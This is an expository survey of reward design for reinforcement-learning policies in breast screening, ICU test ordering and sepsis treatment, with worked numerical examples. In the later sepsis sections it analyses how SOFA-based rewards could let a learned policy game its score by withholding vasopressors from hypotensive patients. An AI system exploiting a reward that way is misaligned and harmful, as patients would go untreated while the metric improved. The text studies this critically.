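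Two risk groups can have the same average delay over all women even though women with cancer wait much longer in one group. In another comparison, Ahuja and colleagues held the average delay nearly equal, at 0.33 months in the low-risk group and 0.35 in the high-risk group. With self-examination, low-risk women had 0.12 mammograms a year and high-risk women had 0.80. But the average includes women who never get cancer and so have no delay. Among those who did get it, detection took 13.7 months in the low-risk group and 4.7 in the high-risk group. A designer who thinks every woman with cancer should wait about equally long needs to average the delay over only the women with cancer.

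For a disease such as pancreatic cancer, where the chance of survival falls quickly, Ahuja and colleagues suggest a penalty that grows with the square of the delay. With the same values of w, the squared penalty led to much more testing, partly because it produces larger numbers. If time is measured in months, a nine-month delay adds 81 under the squared penalty, compared with 9 under the linear one, so the same w gives delay much more influence. Anyone who changes the shape of the penalty therefore has to set w again.

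### More healthy years or fewer deaths

Helmeczi and colleagues solved one breast-screening model with several different rewards, which makes it possible to see what the reward alone does. Each year from age 40 to 100, the policy can wait, order a mammogram, or add an MRI or an ultrasound to the mammogram. They compared maximizing QALYs with minimizing the lifetime risk of dying of breast cancer, and with a weighted mix of the two. These are the results for a woman at average risk with no limit on spending:

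| What the policy optimizes | QALYs | Risk of dying of breast cancer | Average screening cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest death risk | 39.886 | 3.96% | $54,810 |
| Weighted mix | 40.216 | 4.08% | $3,753 |
| Most QALYs | 40.255 | 4.48% | $2,235 |

If the reward counts only deaths, false alarms carry no penalty, so the policy orders a mammogram with an MRI in 92% of years. Compared with the QALY policy, it prevents about 5 more breast cancer deaths per 1,000 women, but the average woman loses 4.4 months of healthy life to tests and false alarms.

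The weighted mix looks like a good compromise. Compared with the QALY policy, it prevents 4 deaths per 1,000 women, but each woman loses 14 quality-adjusted days. That is about 10 QALYs lost per death prevented, after counting the years saved by preventing it. Moving from the mix to the policy with the lowest death risk prevents only 1.2 more deaths per 1,000 and loses 277 QALYs for each.

But the weights behind the compromise need a reason. Helmeczi and colleagues put 0.933 on QALYs and 0.067 on death risk, after dividing QALYs by 40 and multiplying the risk by 10 to bring both to a similar scale. One breast cancer death therefore counts as much as

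(0.067 × 10) / (0.933 / 40) ≈ 29 QALYs

The QALY total already includes the years that a woman loses by dying, so the 29 QALYs are counted in addition to those years. Someone might defend that, for instance on the grounds that people dread cancer more than other causes of death, but Helmeczi and colleagues chose the weights because they gave results clearly different from those of both single objectives. A health service that adopted this policy would also be adopting the 29 QALYs, probably without knowing it.

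The reward also changes when a woman has her mammograms. With an average budget of $850 per woman, an average-risk woman whose results are always negative gets three mammograms under every objective. The policy that minimizes deaths schedules them at ages 51, 61 and 73. The policy that maximizes QALYs schedules them at 51, 60 and 64, because finding a cancer earlier in life saves more years. For a high-risk woman, the objective also changes the number of mammograms, from three when maximizing QALYs to six when minimizing deaths.

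### When an extra scan becomes worthwhile

With the usual deductions, the QALY policy never includes an MRI for an average-risk woman. Helmeczi and colleagues varied the deductions to see what would change that. In the table below, the deduction is half a day for a mammogram alone and one day for a mammogram with ultrasound. The last three columns show the share of yearly decisions.

| Deduction for mammogram with MRI | Deduction for any positive result | Mammogram alone | With MRI | With ultrasound |
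|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days | 28 days | 27.6% | 0% | 11.8% |
| 0.5 days | 28 days | 28.5% | 0.4% | 11.7% |
| 2.5 days | 0 days | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 days | 0 days | 2.3% | 97.7% | 0% |

Reducing the deduction for having an MRI to that for a mammogram changes almost nothing, because the MRI still causes more false alarms. Removing the deduction for positive results leads to a mammogram every year but still no MRI. With both changes, nearly every screen includes an MRI. Either deduction alone is enough to keep MRI out of the policy, so an analyst who varied one number at a time would wrongly conclude that neither does.

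That nearly happened in Cevik's thesis, which includes a separate model with breast density. Cevik lowered the deduction for an MRI from two days to half a day, saw no change, and concluded that the main obstacle was the MRI's low specificity. Raising the specificity by up to 20 percentage points then added at most one MRI in a very-high-risk woman's lifetime. The obstacle could be the deduction and the low specificity together, which only a test that changes both at once would show.

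Whether to add ultrasound to a mammogram is a closer decision. In the model of Helmeczi and colleagues, adding it leads to fewer false alarms but more missed cancers. If the two tests together carry the same penalty as a mammogram alone, and a positive result still carries a 28-day penalty, the QALY policy includes ultrasound in about half of all years and almost never uses a mammogram alone. Raising the penalty for the combined tests by half a day is enough to reverse that preference.

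Prices affect the policy once there is a budget. A mammogram costs $134 in the model, $243 with ultrasound and $1,752 with MRI. With a budget of $850 per woman, the QALY policy for average-risk women includes some ultrasounds if they are free, but none if they add $27. For high-risk women, it includes some MRIs if they add $27, but none if they add $54. An MRI actually adds about $1,600, so even a large discount wouldn't bring it into the policy.

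### A budget instead of a penalty

A designer can control spending by putting a penalty on each test or by limiting the number of tests. Suppose a clinic sees 100 coughing patients a day with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 100 with a 5% chance. With the losses used earlier, an ultrasound scan is worth 7.1 points for each patient in the first group and 3.55 for each in the second, before subtracting the test penalty. The best policy is then to scan every patient in the first group and none in the second, whether the designer sets a penalty of 5 points per scan or a limit of 100 scans a day.

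The penalty and the limit lead to different decisions when the number of patients changes. If twice as many people arrive in the flu season, a penalty of 5 leads to 200 scans, which the clinic may not be able to do. The limit still allows 100, so half the patients at 10% go without. On a quiet day with half as many patients, the penalty leads to only 50 scans and leaves the scanner idle for part of the day, while the limit leaves room for the patients at 5% as well. The limit therefore acts like a penalty that rises when the clinic is busy and falls when it is quiet.

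The flu season also shows why limits can produce odd policies. The 200 patients at 10% are identical in the model, so the best policy under the limit chooses among them at random. Cevik considers random decisions impractical in a clinic and adds a rule that women with the same age and belief get the same action. Helmeczi and colleagues describe the same rule.

A hard constraint is a limit that the policy may not break for any amount of reward. The budgets in these screening models are looser because they limit the average number of mammograms per woman. Cevik explains that a woman with several positive findings can have more mammograms than the limit, as long as others have fewer. This is sensible for a national budget, but it would not work under a rule like Chile's, where, according to Cevik, the public health system provides two mammograms in a woman's lifetime. To apply that rule to every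 woman, the model's state would need to include how many mammograms she has already had, and the policy would then exclude a third even for a woman at very high risk.

The policies don't always keep to the average limit either. When Helmeczi and colleagues simulated 100,000 women, every policy designed for a $1,700 budget exceeded it, in one case by 12%. They attribute this to solving the model on a grid of beliefs. The budget also leaves out biopsies and treatment, so a policy could stay within it and still leave the hospital with large costs for following up false alarms.

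Cevik prefers a limit on mammograms to a price per QALY, because putting a dollar value on a year of life is ethically hard to defend and people disagree about the figure. Cevik also reports that policies under a limit hardly change when the deductions for screening change. This is partly because the limit already sets how many mammograms women get, so the deductions can affect only who gets them and when.

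A budget limit still implies a price per QALY, even if nobody states it. In the simulations by Helmeczi and colleagues, raising the budget for average-risk women from $350 to $850 increased actual spending by $428 and added 0.03 QALYs under the QALY objective, or about $14,000 per QALY. Raising it again to $1,700 added roughly 0.01 QALYs for another $1,030, or about $100,000 per QALY, though rounding makes this second figure very uncertain. A health service that stops at $350 is therefore forgoing QALYs that would cost well below the $50,000 each that many modellers would pay.

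Calculating these prices can also show that money is poorly divided between groups. For high-risk women, raising the budget from $850 to $1,700 costs only about $17,500 per QALY. Giving both groups $850 therefore yields fewer QALYs than moving some of the money to the high-risk women. Cevik reaches a similar conclusion using a model to divide a fixed number of mammograms among risk groups.

### Testing a policy on the model that produced it

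Ayer and colleagues found that their schedules gave more QALYs than the guidelines. This result was almost certain, because the computer searched all possible schedules, including the guidelines, for the one with the most QALYs in that model. If the model is right, the size of the gain is informative, and so is the fall in the number of mammograms, which the search didn't guarantee.

Simulating more patients reduces the effects of chance but doesn't reveal mistakes in the model's assumptions. In the test by Helmeczi and colleagues, the 100,000 simulated women develop cancer at the rates the model assumes, and their mammograms are as accurate as the model assumes. Any mistake in these assumptions affects the policy and its evaluation in the same way.

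Hauskrecht's repeated stress tests show how this can mislead. For the coughing patient at 2%, scanning again after a positive result brought the average loss to 1.59 points, compared with 2 for sending her home, but only if the two scans make independent errors. A simulation that assumes independence will show an improvement of about 20%, however many patients it includes. If the second scan always repeats the first one's error, the same plan loses 2.30 points on average, which is 15% worse than sending her home.

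Ahuja and colleagues explain that modellers test a screening policy on a model estimated from patient records because the records don't show what would have happened to a woman if she had come for screening more often. They also prove that a small enough error in the estimates almost never changes the best policy. The proof doesn't cover errors in the model's structure. For example, their breast cancer model has only two states, healthy and diseased, so it can't represent a non-invasive cancer that might never become dangerous.

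Sensitivity analysis catches some of these errors, but only in the numbers that researchers vary. Helmeczi and colleagues varied deductions and prices but left the accuracy of the tests for future work. Cevik varied accuracy and found that, for a very-high-risk woman with extremely dense breasts, changing the specificity of ultrasound from five points below the assumed value to five points above it raised the recommended number of ultrasounds from 2 to 37. Helmeczi and colleagues also assume that every woman attends all her appointments, but a woman scheduled for three mammograms in her lifetime loses a third of her screening if she misses one.

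These models share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Ayer and colleagues (2009) and Cevik both based their modeling of breast cancer progression on the University of Wisconsin's simulation. Helmeczi and colleagues based part of theirs on a later paper by Cevik, who also co-wrote their study. If cancers grow too slowly in the Wisconsin simulation, all of these models could recommend too few mammograms.

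A better test would be to compute the policy in one model and evaluate it in another that different people built from different data. Suitable models may already exist. Ahuja and colleagues note that the simulations behind American guidelines for colon cancer screening can be more realistic than a POMDP, because they only have to compare schedules that experts propose, not search for the best one.

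## Hospital records: learning which tests to order

Reinforcement learning can use hospital records instead of a model of the disease, but those records cover only the care doctors chose to give. If a new policy recommends a scan for a patient whose doctor sent her home without one, nobody knows what the scan would have shown.

### Grading a policy on other people's decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would have done, using records of patients treated under another one. Suppose a clinic wants to know what would happen if it scanned everyone in a group of 1,000 coughing patients, 50 of whom have pneumonia. Its doctors scanned half of the 250 patients with a fever and a tenth of the 750 without one. Pneumonia affects 14% of the patients with a fever and 2% of those without, so about 19 of the 200 scanned patients have it. That is 9.5%, nearly twice the 5% rate in the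 whole group.

Importance weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to patients whose care was unusual for people like them. A scanned patient with a fever counts as 2 patients, because doctors scanned one in two, and a scanned patient without a fever counts as 10. The estimated number of cases is then

17.5 × 2 + 1.5 × 10 = 50

which is right. It would be wrong if the doctors had also picked out patients who looked grey and nobody had written that down. And if they had never scanned anyone without a fever, no scanned patient could stand in for those 750, and 15 of the 50 cases would drop out of the calculation. More records from the same clinic wouldn't help.

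Long sequences of decisions make this worse. If a policy decides every hour and a doctor agrees with it nine times out of ten, only 8% of patients get care that matches the policy for a full day.

Test ordering is easier than treatment to evaluate from hospital records in one respect, which is that most tests don't change what they measure. A blood count doesn't alter the patient's white cells, so if a record contains both a blood count and a scan, a researcher can replay it under a policy that orders only one of them. Von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings*, call the assumption that tests don't affect the patient "no direct effect", and cite earlier work in which it increased data efficiency fiftyfold. The assumption fails for invasive tests, which can injure the patient. In intensive care it is also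 doubtful for anything measured later, because doctors act on results. For example, a high lactate may lead them to give fluids, which change the next lactate.

The alternative is to assume that doctors ordered tests only for reasons that appear in the record. If neither assumption holds, no method can determine from the records how the policy would perform. A companion paper, *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Static Feature Settings* (2023), deals with the easier case of results that don't change over time, where a policy can choose the order of the tests more freely.

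Researchers have often taken shortcuts with missing results. They may fill in an average value, which makes a test look less informative than it is. They may block the policy from ordering any test that the record lacks, so the policy seems to order fewer tests than it would in a hospital. Or they may keep only the patients who had every test, and these are often the sickest. Von Kleist and colleagues tested all three shortcuts on simulated data with a known right answer and found them biased even when both assumptions held. In another simulation, only 7 patients in 100,000 had every result, and none of the weighting methods could correctly evaluate a policy that orders every test.

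Zhang (2026), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols*, proves that even infinite data may not show how useful extra measurements would be. In one example, a hospital wants to predict a patient's average reading over four time points, but its records contain only the first reading and the average. Two different patterns fit those records exactly. Neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.50 in the first pattern and 0.24 in the second. Measuring the second and third time points would explain 68% of the variation in the average under the first pattern and 83% under the second. The first figure is lower because more strongly correlated readings repeat more of the same information. The hospital can't tell from its records which figure applies, so it would have to take some of the missing measurements to decide whether the extra ones are worth taking. Zhang shows that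 a few well-chosen measurements can be enough.

### Blood tests in intensive care

Policies for choosing sepsis treatments have also been learned from hospital records, but a bad policy for ordering blood tests does less direct harm. In *An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units*, Cheng, Prasad and Engelhardt (2018) trained a policy to order four tests: white cell count, lactate, and two measures of kidney function, creatinine and blood urea nitrogen. Their data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of over 58,000 hospital admissions. They kept 6,060 adults who spent between one and twenty days in intensive care and had at least one reading for each of 20 common measurements. This filter removes patients whose doctors saw no need for one of the tests, and whose records could have shown how people do without it.

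Doctors ordered these tests only two or three times a day, so a statistical model filled in hourly estimates. The reward for each hour has four components:

| Component | Points |
|---|---|
| Patient's condition | 1 if the policy orders any test when the predicted SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, has risen by 2 or more since the last hour |
| Treatment | 1 for each type of treatment that starts in the next hour, such as antibiotics or dialysis, if the policy orders any test now |
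| Information | For each test ordered, the gap between the forecast result and the last measured one, above a minimum size |
| Cost | For each test ordered, minus e^(−t/6), where t is the number of hours since the last one |

The cost component subtracts 0.85 points for repeating a test after one hour, 0.37 after six hours and 0.02 after a day. Since a repeat test is just as painful and expensive after a day as after an hour, the component really penalizes redundancy. The penalties are the same for all four tests, whatever their price.

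The treatment component rewards only tests that come before a treatment. In the pneumonia example, a patient at 30% risk gets antibiotics unless a scan comes back negative, so the scan's whole value is in the treatments it prevents. This component would give no points for a scan that prevents treatment.

The information component favours tests whose results the model already predicts will have changed, but the most useful test may be one whose result is hard to predict. For example, if a patient has a 10% chance of a new infection that would sharply raise the white cell count, the model's average forecast barely changes, so ordering the test may earn no reward.

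Cheng and colleagues kept four separate totals instead of setting exchange rates between the reward components. Their policy orders a test only if ordering does better than not ordering on all four, with an allowance for cost. Ordering nearly always does worse on cost, so the size of the allowance largely determines how many tests the policy orders. They set the allowance so that the policy recommended each test about as many times as doctors had ordered it in the training data. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) uses the study as an example of preferences that are hard to express in a single reward. Matching the doctors' order counts does supply a preference, but it is that of the doctors whose over-testing the policy was meant to correct.

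On 2,424 patients held back from training, the policy recommended 12,358 white cell counts where doctors had ordered 22,172, a cut of 44%. For lactate the cut was 27%. The researchers give no figures for the two kidney tests. If the policy recommended a test several times before the doctor's next order, they counted only the first recommendation. This is reasonable because the record can't supply the result of a recommended test, so the policy may keep recommending it. But the method would also count two separate tests, at 8 a.m. and 3 p.m., as one if the doctor ordered none in between, so the reduction in a working hospital could be much smaller.

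The claim that the policy did better than clinicians is based on several measures, but none of them measures patients' health. Using importance weighting, Cheng and colleagues found that the policy beat the doctors on every component of the reward for all four tests, but only the policy had been trained on that reward. For lactate, the policy beat random ordering on at most one of the three components other than cost. The researchers attribute this partly to doctors rarely ordering lactate.

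The recommended tests also carried about twice as much information as the doctors' tests, and they came earlier. On average, the first recommended white cell count came 13.2 hours before a major treatment, compared with 9.1 hours for the doctors' first count. For lactate, the averages were 15.9 and 14.4 hours. This measure uses the earliest order in the 48 hours before the treatment, so a policy that ordered every test every hour would get the best possible score. It also doesn't show that the earlier result would have been abnormal, or that anyone would have treated the patient sooner because of it.

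### A whole frontier of policies

Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Effective Medical Diagnosis*, trained policies that buy panels of blood tests one at a time and then predict whether the patient has a condition. They wanted to maximize the F1 score, a common measure of accuracy when few patients are ill:

F1 = found cases / (found cases + ½ × (false alarms + missed cases))

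A system that always answers "healthy" would be right for 95% of patients at 5% risk, but its F1 score would be zero.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward that adds up, with a fixed number of points for each found case. The F1 score doesn't work like that. The table shows what one improvement is worth among 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have pneumonia, with the usual scan and with a better one:

| | F1 | Gain from finding one more case | Gain from one fewer false alarm |
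|---|---|---|---|
| 45 found, 5 missed, 95 false alarms | 0.474 | 0.0080 | 0.0025 |
| 45 found, 5 missed, 5 false alarms | 0.900 | 0.0109 | 0.0091 |

How much a correct answer for one patient raises the F1 score depends on the answers for all the other patients, so no fixed reward per patient can add up to that score.

Yu and colleagues get round this with a short argument. Take the policy with the highest F1 score for a given budget. No other policy within that budget can find as many cases and also clear more healthy patients, because its F1 score would then be higher. So the best policy is also the one that clears the most healthy patients, given a limit on spending and a minimum number of found cases. Both limits can be turned into prices, which gives an ordinary reward:

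1 for each healthy patient cleared + λ for each case found − ρ × the price of each panel

Every policy with the best F1 score for its budget maximizes this reward for some λ and ρ, but many pairs of these weights give policies that are not the best for any budget. Yu and colleagues therefore trained policies for 190 pairs and kept those with the highest F1 score at each cost. These policies form the cost-accuracy frontier.

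They tested the method on three tasks: detecting abnormal ferritin (a sign of too little or too much stored iron), predicting acute kidney injury in intensive care, and predicting which patients with sepsis would die in hospital. For each task, the table compares one learned policy with the best conventional model given every panel and the best conventional model given the same two panels for every patient.

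| Task | Records | F1 with all panels | F1 with two fixed panels | F1 with learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferritin | 43,472 | 0.627 at $290 | 0.571 at $92 | 0.624 at $62 |
| Kidney injury | 23,950 | 0.494 at $591 | 0.491 at $92 | 0.495 at $97 |
| Death from sepsis | 5,783 | 0.517 at $591 | 0.502 at $92 | 0.562 at $90 |

The learned policies cut the cost by 79%, 84% and 85%. In the kidney and sepsis tasks, however, most of the saving comes from one panel, the arterial blood gas, which measures oxygen, carbon dioxide and acidity and accounts for $473 of the $591 total. A hospital that dropped this panel for every patient and kept the rest would save 80% without machine learning. For kidney injury, the two fixed panels did about as well as the learned policy and cost slightly less.

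The learned policy did better in the sepsis task, but the test data contained only 579 patients, of whom about 84 died, so chance may explain some of the gap. The ferritin task gives the best evidence for choosing panels patient by patient, because no panel in that task costs more than $66. When the researchers gave everyone the two panels that the policy chose most often, the F1 score was 0.585 and the cost was $74, both worse than with the learned policy.

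A single test penalty gives a designer one policy, while a frontier shows the alternatives before anyone has to commit to a value. In the ferritin task, for instance, buying every panel costs another $228 per patient and raises the F1 score by 0.003, which few hospitals would want. Someone still has to pick a point on the frontier, and that choice implies a price in dollars for each point of F1.

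The frontier also looks slightly better than it is, because Yu and colleagues measured all 190 policies on the test patients and drew it through the highest scores, some of which will have been high partly by chance. A hospital that picked a policy from the frontier should check it on new patients.

### The value judgment inside the F1 score

The F1 score has no setting for how bad a missed case is, but the formula implies one. For a small change in a policy, missing one more case lowers the score as much as

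2/F1 − 1

extra false alarms. For the learned policies this comes to 2.2 false alarms for ferritin, 3.0 for kidney injury and 2.6 for death from sepsis. The pneumonia table used 10. Nobody chose these ratios by thinking about patients, and they change whenever the tests improve. At an F1 score of 0.9, a missed case counts as only 1.2 false alarms, although missing it does the patient just as much harm.

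The ratio also sets the probability above which the policy should predict the condition. This threshold is half the F1 score, or 28% in the sepsis task, so the policy should predict survival for a patient with a one in four chance of dying. That threshold is probably too high if a doctor would use the prediction to decide who gets closer monitoring.

Yu and colleagues' method also works with another measure, the average of the shares of sick and healthy patients correctly identified. Because 14.5% of the sepsis patients died, this measure counts a missed death as being as bad as 5.9 false alarms and lowers the cut-off for predicting death to a 14.5% risk. A patient with a 20% risk would then be predicted to die instead of survive. Both measures are standard, and researchers can report either without mentioning that their choice determines how heavily a missed death counts relative to a false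 alarm.

### Repeated tests and clinicians' rules

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Diagnostic Decision Pathways Using Electronic Health Records* (Muyama, Neuraz and Coulet, 2024) uses a simpler reward. A correct diagnosis earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Ordering the same test twice loses 1 point and ends the episode. A new test has no penalty when the task is to diagnose the cause of anemia, but has its own penalty when the task is to diagnose lupus, an autoimmune disease.

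The anemia reward therefore penalizes a repeated test as much as a wrong diagnosis. That makes sense in the anemia data, where each test has one fixed result and repeating it only wastes a step. In a hospital, the same rule would stop a doctor from checking whether a bleeding patient's hemoglobin was still falling. Cheng and colleagues' penalty, which fades with time, suits such a patient much better. The anemia reward also does little to keep the workup short, since it doesn't penalize new tests.

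Muyama and colleagues used synthetic patient records rather than real hospital records, and labelled them with a published decision tree for anemia and a scoring system for lupus. This avoids the problem of missing tests, because the researchers know every result. They could also remove or corrupt results to see how well the method performed without complete, accurate data. The best policies were about as accurate as conventional classifiers. But a correct diagnosis on these data means agreeing with the tree or the scoring system, so the study can't show that the policy would help patients whom those guidelines serve badly.

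Clinical rules enter the reward directly in another system. Ji, Amaral and colleagues (2025), in *ExOSITO*, chose among ten common blood tests for the following day, using records of 57,212 intensive care stays in the United States and 32,216 in Switzerland. Their reward is

expected change in the results − β₁ × departures from the rules − β₂ × cost

Senior intensive care doctors helped write the rules. For example, a patient who gets a blood transfusion needs a blood count, and one whose airway pressure rises by 25% needs an arterial blood gas. The policy loses points if it leaves out a test that a rule requires, or orders one that no rule requires and the patient's doctor didn't order. It can keep or drop the doctor's other tests without losing points for departing from the rules. The penalty for adding tests protects patients from strange recommendations, but it also applies when the policy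 finds a useful test that the rules don't include and the doctor overlooked.

A reward built from rules also depends on those rules being written correctly. One rule in the published list calls for a calcium profile if phosphate is "greater than 0.6 or greater than 1.8". The first "greater" should presumably be "less". If the code contained the same error, nearly every patient with a normal phosphate level would count as needing the test.

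The policy reduced relative cost only slightly, from 0.67 under the doctors to 0.66 in the American data and from 0.55 to 0.52 in the Swiss data. The score for leaving out required tests fell further, from 1.24 to 0.67 and from 0.98 to 0.50. That is an improvement by the rules' standard, but it falls short of the claim in the paper's summary that the policy omits no vital orders. A version without the safeguard that keeps the policy close to what doctors do left out fewer required tests in both datasets but cost more than the doctors did.

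Ji and colleagues decided against off-policy evaluation because the records don't measure how useful a test was to the doctor, and the doctors' orders don't cover enough of the possible combinations. These are good reasons, but the decision means that the policy is compared with doctors mainly on its own reward function.

### What else the tests were for

A blood test ordered for one reason often helps with another. Yu and colleagues' kidney policy can skip the arterial blood gas because the test does little to predict kidney injury. But three of the rules in *ExOSITO* call for it after a change in the patient's breathing or ventilator settings. If the policy skipped the test and nobody noticed that a ventilator was set wrongly, the F1 score for kidney injury would not fall.

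The blood gas can be worth keeping even if it helps few patients in other ways. At $100,000 per QALY, its $473 cost equals about 1.7 days of full health. If preventing a death saves 5 QALYs, the test pays for itself by preventing one death in about every 1,050 patients, even if it gives no information about their kidneys. A $44 blood count needs to prevent only one in about 11,000. The study measured none of these benefits, so the 84% and 85% savings apply only to predicting one label. The ferritin saving has a different limit, since a hospital could measure ferritin directly and predicting it is never worth more than that test costs.

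Newer systems have the same gap. The main results for *CDPR*, a language-model agent from August 2026, cover diagnostic accuracy and the number and price of examinations, but not what the examinations are used for besides diagnosis.

Savings should hold up better when the test result would not be useful for any purpose. *Reducing inappropriate infectious disease serology tests through the use of decision support* describes two simple tools in a Canadian province's electronic health record that target blood tests for infections. Many of these tests are unnecessary because the patient was tested recently or is already known to be immune. In one year the tools cancelled more than 113,000 of nearly 1.7 million tests, or about 7%. That is far below 85%, but these were real orders in hospitals and clinics.

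The laboratories saved roughly a quarter of a million Canadian dollars on reagents, or just over $2 per cancelled test. Savings on staff time and blood draws would add to that. Yu and colleagues estimate savings by multiplying the number of cancelled tests by an average price, but this probably overstates what a hospital saves, because it keeps the machines and most of the staff. They also note that removing one test from a panel may save little.

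Some of the saving from the intensive care policies would probably last, because repeating a white cell count after an hour seldom adds much useful information, whatever the test is for. Dropping a whole panel is riskier. Before doing so, a hospital could keep ordering it for a random sample of patients and record every decision that the results changed, including decisions unrelated to the label.

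## Hospital records: rewards for treatment in intensive care

Much of the research on policies that choose treatments concerns sepsis. Besides antibiotics, doctors often give patients with sepsis intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Nobody knows the best doses for each patient, so researchers hoped to find better ones in the records of past patients.

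### Survival alone or points along the way

The simplest reward is positive if the patient survives and negative if the patient dies. It measures what patients want, but it arrives only once, after the last decision. The sepsis records used in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) contained an average of 13 decisions per patient, one every four hours. When one of these patients dies, the reward doesn't show which decision led to the death, so the learner needs data from many more patients to find out.

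Intermediate rewards give the learner points after every decision, for example when a blood result improves. The learner gets feedback sooner, but a better blood result is only a proxy for survival. Designers usually combine short-term scores of how ill the patient is with a long-term outcome such as survival, according to *Beyond Prediction*, a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025).

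Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to make learning easier. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* describes a form of it that leaves the best policy unchanged. The extra points cancel out over time, as the scan bonus and the extra scan penalty did. For example, the algorithm loses points when a patient's predicted risk of death rises and gets them back when the risk falls again. Any other form of intermediate reward can change which policy is best.

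### The sepsis rewards of 2017 and 2018

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a policy called the AI Clinician in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It sorts patients into 750 states and chooses one of 25 treatments every four hours, combining five dose levels of fluids with five of vasopressors. The reward depended only on whether the patient survived to 90 days, with 100 points for survival and −100 for death. On average, the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors had given.

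Even this reward depends slightly on time, because it has a discount factor of 0.99 per step. A death 13 steps away subtracts 88 points instead of 100. Gottesman and colleagues used a factor of 0.95, which reduces the penalty for the same death to 51 points, so a policy could gain a lot by postponing a death it can't prevent.

A year before the AI Clinician, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, had used a reward with intermediate points. They trained a policy on 17,898 patients, with the same 25 kinds of treatment. A patient who survived earned 15 points at the end and one who died lost 15. At every earlier step, the reward was

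C₀ × [1 if SOFA is unchanged and above 0] + C₁ × (new SOFA − old SOFA) + C₂ × tanh(new lactate − old lactate)

with C₀ = −0.025, C₁ = −0.125 and C₂ = −2. The SOFA score runs from 0 to 24 and rises as organs fail. Lactate rises when the tissues get too little oxygen. The function tanh squeezes any change into the range from −1 to 1, which stops one extreme blood result from outweighing everything else.

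Suppose a patient's SOFA score falls from 9 to 8 in four hours and her lactate falls from 4 to 3 millimoles per litre. The SOFA score has changed, so the first term is zero. The other two give

−0.125 × (−1) − 2 × tanh(−1) = 0.125 + 1.523 ≈ 1.65 points

The rewards for survival and death differ by 30 points, so, ignoring discounting, this one step counts as much as raising her chance of survival by 5.5 percentage points. Nearly all of the step's reward comes from lactate. If lactate enters the formula in its usual unit, a fall of 1 earns as much reward as a 12-point fall in SOFA, which is half the scale.

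Raghu and colleagues wanted the reward to penalize high SOFA scores, but its first term is a small, flat delay penalty for any patient who is still ill. A patient whose score stays at 20 loses 0.025 points per step, the same as a patient whose score stays at 2.

The lactate term also does not cancel out over time. If lactate rises by 2 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next two, it returns to its starting level. The rise subtracts 1.93 points and each fall adds 1.52, so the policy gains 1.12 points for a sharp deterioration followed by a slow recovery. That gain is equivalent to an increase of nearly 4 percentage points in the chance of survival.

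Later researchers kept using these scores. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2018) uses the same formula and the same 15 points. *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (2023) gives 100 points for 90-day survival and treats changes in SOFA and lactate as separate signals. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) bases its sepsis reward on SOFA alone.

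### A drug that makes the score worse

The cardiovascular part of the SOFA score rises with the dose of vasopressor. In the standard score, a patient with low blood pressure and no vasopressor gets 1 point for this part, and the same patient on a high dose gets 4. This makes sense when doctors choose the dose, because sicker patients need more of the drug. When a policy chooses the dose, it can improve the score by withholding the drug, even if the patient's blood pressure stays dangerously low.

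In the formula used by Raghu and colleagues, the incentive to withhold is small. Raising the score by 3 points subtracts 0.375 from the reward. A 1.25-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival would offset that, as would an extra fall of about 0.2 in lactate. The 0.375 is also added back when the patient comes off the drug, unless she is still on it when her record ends, 48 hours after the sepsis began.

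The incentive to withhold vasopressors is stronger when the reward penalizes the level of the score at every step. The 2024 reward includes a penalty proportional to tanh(SOFA − 6), because deaths become much more common above a score of 6. If a vasopressor raises a patient's score from 5 to 8, this penalty goes from near its minimum to near its maximum and stays there as long as the patient needs the drug. A rise from 10 to 13 changes the penalty by less than a thousandth as much. The incentive is therefore greatest for moderately ill patients, and checking only the sickest might miss it.

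In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built simulated sepsis patients from hospital records. They subtract a patient's SOFA score from the reward for as long as that score lasts, and they subtract a separate penalty for vasopressors. The SOFA score, as they point out, depends on the treatment as well as on the patient, so the same vasopressor dose lowers the reward twice. Blood pressure isn't among the six measurements that describe a patient. In the hand-written part of the simulator, vasopressors raise lactate and lower urine output, so any benefit has to come from the part learned from data.

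SOFA is also the main measure of success in *MedGym*. Policies trained for individual patients ended with an average score of 5.6, compared with 7.3 for policies trained on all patients. Some of that difference could come from giving less vasopressor, since lower doses improve the score directly.

For patients with dangerously low blood pressure, Wang and colleagues use a different reward, which gives one point while the pressure is between 65 and 80 mmHg and subtracts up to 0.8 points for the drug. Treatment can therefore increase the reward. But raising the pressure from 60 to 65 adds only 0.16 points, so if lactate doesn't change, the gain exceeds the drug penalty only when the dose is less than about 45% of the maximum. A doctor can judge whether that threshold is sensible much more easily than they can judge a dose penalty contained within the SOFA score.

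None of these studies shows a policy withholding vasopressors to improve a patient's SOFA score. However, the policy trained by Raghu and colleagues differed from doctors' practice in patients with scores above 15, and *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* reports that it recommended lower doses for severely ill patients. Raghu and colleagues attributed the difference to having few such patients, and warned against relying on the policy for them.

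Gottesman and colleagues also found that learned policies recommended minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, but their reward counted only survival, so this behaviour can appear without a SOFA term in the reward. Nor does including a SOFA term always lead to less treatment. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) rewarded improvements in SOFA and lactate, and its policy would have given vasopressors to 14.1% of patients in the first two hours, whereas doctors gave them to 10.7%.

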